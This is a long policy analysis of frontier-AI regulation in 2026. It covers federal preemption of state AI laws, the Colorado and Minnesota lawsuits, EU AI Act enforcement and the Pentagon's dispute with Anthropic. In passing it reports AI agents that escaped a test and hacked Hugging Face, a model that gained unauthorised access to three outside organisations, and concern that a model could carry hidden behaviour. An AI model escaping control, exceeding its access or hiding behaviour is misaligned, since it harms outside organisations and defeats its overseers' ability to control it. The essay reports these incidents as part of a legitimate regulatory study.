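Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, contrasts the order with the statutes in which Congress overrode state rules on airline prices and vehicle emissions. Those statutes changed the law, whereas the task force has to persuade a judge to block each state law. The firm expects this to be slow because the Commerce Department must refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. However, the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed, which can shorten the process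 slightly. Either way, the Justice Department needs a legal argument that would have worked without the order.

### The Commerce Clause after the pork case

One possible ground for challenging state AI laws is the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade. Trump claimed in the order that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. xAI expanded on this argument in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over an AI discrimination law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI objected that the law could apply to a system anywhere if it affected a single Colorado resident. It also argued that the cost of retraining models nationwide would be "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

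The Supreme Court made such arguments much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule.

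The producers also argued that the law's costs to interstate trade far outweighed its benefits, and lost five to four. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh money against a moral interest in animal welfare. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Six justices kept the balancing test, however, so a state law with very high costs and little local benefit could still fail it.

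SB 53 is in a better position than the pork law. It treats developers inside and outside California alike, and most of its duties involve writing and reporting. It doesn't require developers to retrain a model. Its benefit, a lower chance of mass death, is at least as hard to compare with compliance costs as the welfare of pigs. A challenger would have a better case against a state law that forced developers to change a model nationwide, or against two state laws with incompatible requirements.

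### Conflict with existing federal statutes

The FTC's proposed policy statement tries to base preemption on an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the commission's reasoning. AI companies advertise their models as accurate, and customers believe them. If a state makes a company liable for statistically unequal results across protected groups, the company may secretly steer its model away from accurate answers, which would deceive customers. Since a state cannot require what federal law forbids, the FTC (2026) concludes that federal law overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict, even without an express statement from Congress.

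The commission's own remedy undermines this conclusion, because it lets a company pursue goals other than accuracy if the company clearly and conspicuously tells users. A company subject to Colorado's rules could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model and prominently disclosing the adjustment. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but that is the weaker form of conflict preemption, and the FTC Act does not expressly override state law. A policy statement is also not binding on its own. PPC Land notes that courts have not yet tested the theory.

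Critics from different political traditions worry about the power the FTC would gain. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the government making itself "the arbiter of truth". The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but urges the commission to take a restrained view of its Section 5 authority. The concern is reasonable, because an agency that can punish a company for undisclosed ideological steering has to decide which answers are neutral.

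Even if a court accepted the theory, it would have little effect on frontier safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they do not regulate what models answer. A developer can publish a risk assessment and report a theft of model weights without changing its models' outputs.

An FCC reporting standard would threaten state AI laws more directly, since it would cover the same subject. But Congress gave the FCC powers over communication by wire and radio. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after disclaiming its authority to regulate in that area. The FCC has struggled to show that its powers cover selling internet access, and it would now have to explain why they cover training a language model.

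A federal standard could affect SB 53 without a lawsuit, because the law lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. The administration could therefore get some of the uniformity it wants by writing a good rule that a federal agency has the power to issue.

### Using broadband money as leverage

The order also tries to make states give up their AI laws in return for federal money. In 2021, Congress set aside about $42 billion to extend internet access through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Trump directed the Commerce Department to deny states with onerous AI laws the part of their BEAD money not needed for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". He told other agencies to consider a similar condition on their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify for those grants by agreeing not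 to enforce it while receiving the money.

For SB 53 that agreement would be nearly as good as repeal, since nobody but the state can collect the law's penalties.

Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, they relate to the purpose of the spending, and they leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had left states no real choice when it threatened to withhold all their Medicaid money, which could exceed a tenth of a state's budget. By contrast, California's whole BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion over several years, and the state spends more than $300 billion a year. California would probably lose an argument that the threat to its BEAD money was coercive, though it could also afford to ignore the threat.

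The states have better arguments about authority and relevance. Congress controls federal spending, and the broadband statute does not mention AI regulation. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised the condition. In an attempt to link AI regulation to broadband, the order requires the Commerce Department to describe how differing AI laws endanger broadband projects. But a duty to report that a developer has lost control of a model seems unlikely to make it harder to lay cable in a rural county.

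The Senate's 99 to 1 vote adds to the difficulty, because the provision it removed also tied broadband money to state AI laws. The administration would have to make the awkward claim that Congress had already authorised in 2021 what the Senate refused to enact in 2025. However, a rejected bill does not change the law, and judges are wary of drawing conclusions from one.

### The Colorado case

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first state AI law that the Justice Department moved against. Enacted in May 2024, it covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they trained their systems and what risks of discrimination they foresaw. These duties applied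 regardless of how capable a model was.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. Besides its Commerce Clause argument, it claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its Grok models say, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join on 24 April, and the court agreed.

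The department adopted only the equal protection claim. It first argued that the law compels discrimination. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. The department reasoned that a developer who could be liable for the gap alone would adjust the scores by sex, and some men would lose places because they are men. The department also objected to an exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, which it said allowed intentional discrimination.

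The exemption was easier to challenge because courts are suspicious of laws that permit different treatment by race. The argument against liability for unequal results would also count against federal employment law, which has imposed a form of that liability since the 1970s. A developer can often reduce a gap without scoring men and women differently, by removing a poor predictor of job performance. Barnes & Thornburg points out that a win for the department could also limit what federal agencies may require.

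No judge ruled on these issues. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to pause the case because they expected the legislature to amend the law. According to their motion, quoted in StateScoop (2026), Weiser did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a federal judge granted the pause the following Monday.

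Colorado then repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new statute, SB 26-189, focuses on disclosure and consumer rights when businesses use automated systems to make decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC has complained that it "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. In October, ahead of a public hearing on Weiser's proposed rules, the lawsuit was still open and enforcement was still suspended, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

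The administration got much of what it wanted, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. The legislature had already postponed the law, and both Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had criticised it and warned about a patchwork of state rules. The House passed the replacement 57 to 6, 15 days after the department stepped in. I think judging by that timing alone would give the department too much credit, because the law had faced two years of local opposition.

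 The department put pressure on a law that was already close to collapse.

### Minnesota and the task force's record

The department had less success in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" technology, AI that generates realistic images of people's intimate parts. Violations carry penalties of $500,000 each. xAI sued in July 2026, just before the ban took effect. The department did not join the suit but filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views without becoming a party. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited the December order, objected that Minnesota's definition of intimate parts was broader than the federal one, and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

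Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, says he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes Frank as stressing that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously". He evidently did not think an argument about national economic policy outweighed that.

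The task force that the attorney general created in January has achieved little in these two cases. xAI started both, and neither has produced a ruling that a state AI law is invalid. It is unclear whether the task force was responsible for the Colorado result, since Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. The department formed another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

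No frontier safety law seems to have faced a court challenge. xAI's suits concern discrimination, sexual images and, in California, the disclosure of training data. The Justice Department would struggle to reuse its Colorado strategy against SB 53. It entered the Colorado case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers equal protection suits, and SB 53 does not classify people by race or sex. A First Amendment challenge to the duty to publish risk assessments looks more promising, but a developer could bring one without the order.

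### How heavy a burden the differing laws impose

The administration's economic argument is plausible in principle. Companies need legal review of each new state law even if it doesn't require them to change anything, and a company with one national product may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Large companies can spread these costs over more revenue than start-ups can.

The best-known estimate of such costs comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours federal preemption, projected that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure assumes that every state legislates, and privacy laws reach almost any business with customer records, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of laws that cover a handful of AI developers.

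Suppose each additional state frontier law costs a large developer $1 million a year in staff and legal time. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, three laws would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue, while fifty separate laws would cost $50 million, or 10%, which would be a serious burden. The $1 million is an assumption, but the case for preemption clearly depends on how many states legislate and how much their laws differ.

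Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes, bias and automated decisions. Most bills never become law, and only three states have enacted frontier safety statutes, which have similar terms.

This reply works well for frontier safety laws, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint. Frontier developers must also obey state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, and xAI says Colorado's original law might have forced it to redesign or retrain Grok. If that is right, the heaviest burdens come from laws on how people use AI. Congress could address those burdens without changing the rules on incident reports or safety frameworks.

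The order has also added some uncertainty. A company that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado's new law could face an FTC deception claim if it discloses the change badly. It must still prepare for the state law, because no court has set that law aside. The order has not relieved frontier developers of any duty under SB 53, and it offers no federal safeguard against the risks SB 53 addresses.

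Public opinion gives the administration little support for removing state rules without replacing them. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. They favored keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. The question did not mention states, so many respondents might be content with a single federal law. They would have less reason to welcome an order that attacks state laws before Congress has passed a federal one.

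## The European Union's mandate and its negotiated code of practice

The European Union (EU) has a single binding law on frontier models for its whole market, which the United States lacks. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of these models began to apply a year later. Because the Act describes these duties in broad terms, independent experts negotiated a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Developers may decline to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

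### What the AI Act requires

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which include frontier models and many weaker ones. It covers any developer that places such a model on the EU market, even one based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the basic duties. Each developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on its model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk".

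Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's stricter rules but outside SB 53. At the chip speed and price used earlier for California, 10^25 operations would cost only about $14 million. The EU also has no revenue threshold, so its stricter rules can reach much smaller companies.

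The threshold creates only a presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate a model trained with less computation if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments veto the change, whereas California and New York would probably need new legislation to change theirs. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

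Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

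Unlike SB 53, a lighter disclosure law, the Act lets regulators decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate.

The penalties are much larger too. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with €5 million in turnover could in theory be fined three times that amount, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

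Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### How the code of practice fills in the details

Article 55 does not specify how much cybersecurity is adequate or which tests count as state of the art. The code provides that detail until European standards bodies eventually supply technical standards.

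Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* reports that they wrote three drafts and missed the original May 2025 target. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Developers had good reason to take part because the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if the negotiation failed.

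The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must write a safety framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept and commits not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level.

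Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report describing the risks it found, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases it must also have independent evaluators test the model. The developer still chooses its own limits, as in California, but a regulator with technical staff sees the reasoning and can object.

The chapter also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

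| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day rule seems to cover an event like the Hugging Face hack, which California's law may miss. But like California's deadline, it is weak when a developer is slow to notice an attack.

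### What developers gain by signing

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

But signing the code does not make a developer immune from enforcement. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. Its preamble describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they do not create a presumption of conformity, under which regulators would treat a company as obeying the law because it followed an official standard. A signatory could follow the code and still lose an enforcement case, although the Commission would have to explain why a code it had publicly called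 adequate was not enough.

A developer that declines to sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It might submit its own safety framework, test results and security audits, and explain how they satisfy each part of Article 55. A company that refuses a testing agreement with the American government has no such obligation.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The Commission's list of full signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It complained in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached.

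Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was formally wrong, because the code is by its own terms guidance that creates no new obligations, but he had a point in practice. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If officials measure everyone against the code, a company that doesn't sign still has to do roughly what signatories do.

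DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list. They publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone in Europe can download a copy. The Commission could fine them or order a recall, but it could not retrieve the downloaded copies. The mandate is thus strongest against developers that sell access to models on their own servers, and most of those developers have signed.

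### Harmonisation as a European ceiling

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and national courts must set aside conflicting national laws. The EU based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of its founding treaty, which permits laws that harmonise national rules to improve the single market. Once the EU has fully harmonised a subject, a national government can have stricter rules only on a few narrow grounds and with the Commission's approval.

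Suppose France required developers to report to a French agency within 24 hours every incident that Article 55 already covers. A developer could ask a French court to disregard the French rule and would probably win. In American terms, the EU rule is close to a federal ceiling.

The EU has also centralised enforcement. The omnibus preamble confirms that the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, so a frontier developer deals with one regulator instead of 27. This has probably avoided a lot of delay. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for the rest of the Act, though the deadline was August 2025.

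The EU's limits on national AI rules have exceptions. Member states keep control of national security, may protect workers more strongly, and can still pass criminal laws on what people do with AI. In 2025, for example, Italy made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. A frontier developer may therefore need legal advice in several countries, even though its duties on systemic risk are the same across the EU.

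This form of preemption is easier to defend than Trump's December 2025 order because the EU put a substantive mandate in place of the national rules it displaced, and because national governments took part in the decision. Their ministers voted on the Act, and their representatives sit on the AI Board, which joined the Commission in endorsing the code. American states have no comparable vote in Congress, let alone on an executive order. Like any ceiling on local rules, the Act allows fewer local experiments, and a mistake in it affects the whole market until the EU amends it.

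The Act looks secure in court. The deadline for challenging it directly in the EU's courts passed in 2024. A developer that is fined can still argue that the underlying rule is invalid, and in 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a tobacco advertising law because it went beyond what the single market required. But companies offer the same frontier models across the EU, often from a single website, which makes the single-market justification for the Act fairly strong. The more serious legal dispute is about which models the Act covers.

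### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers began on 2 August 2026 for newer models and begin a year later for those already on the market when the duties took effect. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion fails. Even then, if a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

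The Hugging Face hack tested this approach before the enforcement powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to be more active. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said that "Europe's response to it has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

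The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and that the copyright questions were aimed especially at those that had avoided voluntary talks. If so, avoiding those talks has already brought closer scrutiny.

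The Commission's tone hardened in September. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke publicly about the AI Office's requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and wanted to know more about the Hugging Face hack and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

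The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules by early December. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this is weak evidence about whether it eventually will. Still, the Commission moved from voluntary documents to formal questions within weeks of gaining the power to ask them. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers now risks a fine for that alone.

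Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's best argument is probably that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks arising from a model's development, and that Article 52 requires them to give notice as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold. Neither duty would make much sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release.

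The Commission's reply is persuasive for a model that later goes on sale, or for a test version of one already on the market, but weaker for a model that the developer never releases. A gap there would be serious, because developers may use their most capable models internally for months. SB 53 at least requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

Staffing is another limit. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, estimated that about 35 work on enforcement, or roughly one for each company that received a request. Touzet wants those staff to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites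 a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The omnibus gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. When investigating these systems, the office can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers apply to the finished system, while for the underlying model the Commission still relies on requests for information, its own evaluations, corrective measures and fines.

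Pressure from Washington could also discourage fines. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most developers of systemic-risk models are American. Before enforcement began, Touzet and other campaigners argued in a letter to the Commission that the rules would lose credibility if it never used penalties.

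### Costs and delays

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause to the Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The omnibus delayed those rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and its preamble says that compliance had become "heavier than expected".

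This concession is weaker evidence against the frontier rules than it sounds. The preamble cites late technical standards and slow national authorities, which are problems with the high-risk rules. The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, for which a code was available and the Commission was the only regulator.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable measurement of what those duties cost. The main costs are likely to be evaluations, outside testers, security and the staff who write reports for the AI Office. A large developer already does much of this work, so the burden would be heavier for a European start-up that has just spent $14 million on a training run and has little revenue. The omnibus simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, but mostly for high-risk systems, so it does little to help such a start-up.

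Evidence that the AI Act delays releases is also thin. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after questions from a data protection regulator, and Apple held back AI features in 2024, citing competition law. Meta withheld some models from Europe that year and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. These delays all happened before the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, so they don't show how much delay the Act itself causes. They do show that European law as a whole can slow releases, and a company already worried about privacy and competition rules may see the Act as one more reason to launch elsewhere first.

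Not all small companies want lighter rules for frontier developers. Many build products on models they cannot inspect, and the Act entitles them to information about those models. The AI Office has opened a channel for them to complain about developers that withhold it. This helps explain why the Digital SME Alliance criticised the Commission for doing too little about the Hugging Face hack.

### Who shaped the code

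The EU's elected parliament and its member governments adopted the AI Act after more than three years of public debate. The code of practice had a weaker democratic basis, because unelected experts wrote the rules that matter most in daily practice. The Commission defends the process by citing the experts' independence and the large number of participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the drafters had held special workshops for large developers while giving civil society groups far fewer chances to speak. Organisations representing writers, musicians and other creators later complained that the final package failed to protect their work. The drafters needed developers' technical knowledge, which is a reason to publish what developers said in those workshops so that others can respond. The objections from Meta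 and xAI show that industry did not get everything it wanted either.

The omnibus made approval of the code less formal. The original Act let the Commission give a code legal force throughout the EU through an implementing act, on which representatives of the member states vote. The EU removed that option in July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. This makes the code easier to update as models change, but gives national governments less control over a document that officials increasingly treat as the standard.

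Individual developers are better protected because the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let them respond before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The public sees much less because the Act's confidentiality rules protect the information developers submit. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether the AI Office bargains well with developers unless it publishes the commitments it accepts and explains why it accepted them.

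## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

A government can set rules for how it uses a frontier model in the purchase contract, which few outsiders will read. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, negotiated for months with Anthropic over whether the military could use the company's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to allow either use, and the Pentagon excluded the company from the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

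### The agreement and Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025, the Pentagon began using versions of Claude built for national security work. In July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into use across the department.

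Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it might never have known if officials broke it.

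The limits caused little trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From "any lawful use" to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

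Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law gives the president power over private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

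The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally determined under two statutes that Anthropic's products were a supply chain risk. A Pentagon memo later that week ordered officials to remove the products within 180 days.

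Negotiations continued anyway, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment two days earlier, emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here".

### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also objected to mass surveillance, partly because, as Amodei told the Pentagon, AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), from the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, likewise treats the contract's limit on surveillance as important because existing law offers too little protection.

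The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

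Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who could stop the military from changing its plans than about the plans themselves. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defense secretary can rewrite that directive without asking Congress, so a promise to stay within the law is weaker than it sounds when the Pentagon writes some of the rules.

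Michael's technical worry was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and government lawyers did not dispute this. They argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build unwanted behaviour into a later version. The Pentagon reduces that danger by testing each new version and deciding when to deploy it. However, testing a frontier model cannot rule out hidden behaviour.

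### Two statutes with different definitions

Both statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier without the hearing that normally precedes a ban on a government contractor. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

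The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It also gives the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to hear challenges. Lawfare explains that the law could be used to exclude a company from all federal contracts. It found only one publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025, before Hegseth's.

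Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts. The San Francisco case, before Judge Lin, also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No; it openly insisted on contract terms and sabotaged nothing | Yes; it shapes how Claude works, and its motives do not matter |
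| Did the Pentagon retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic receive fair notice? | No; the Pentagon showed no urgency | Yes; notice after the exclusion was enough |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans set aside | Exclusion stands |

### The San Francisco ruling on retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

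Courts give the government more leeway to restrict speech when it is managing its own employees and contractors. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they weigh the value of the speech against the government's need to run its operations effectively. Lin decided that *Pickering* did not apply, because telling private companies not to deal with Anthropic goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too.

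Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced its punishment, and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had increased because the company acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also behaved as if it didn't believe its own warning. Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with advanced cyber capabilities.

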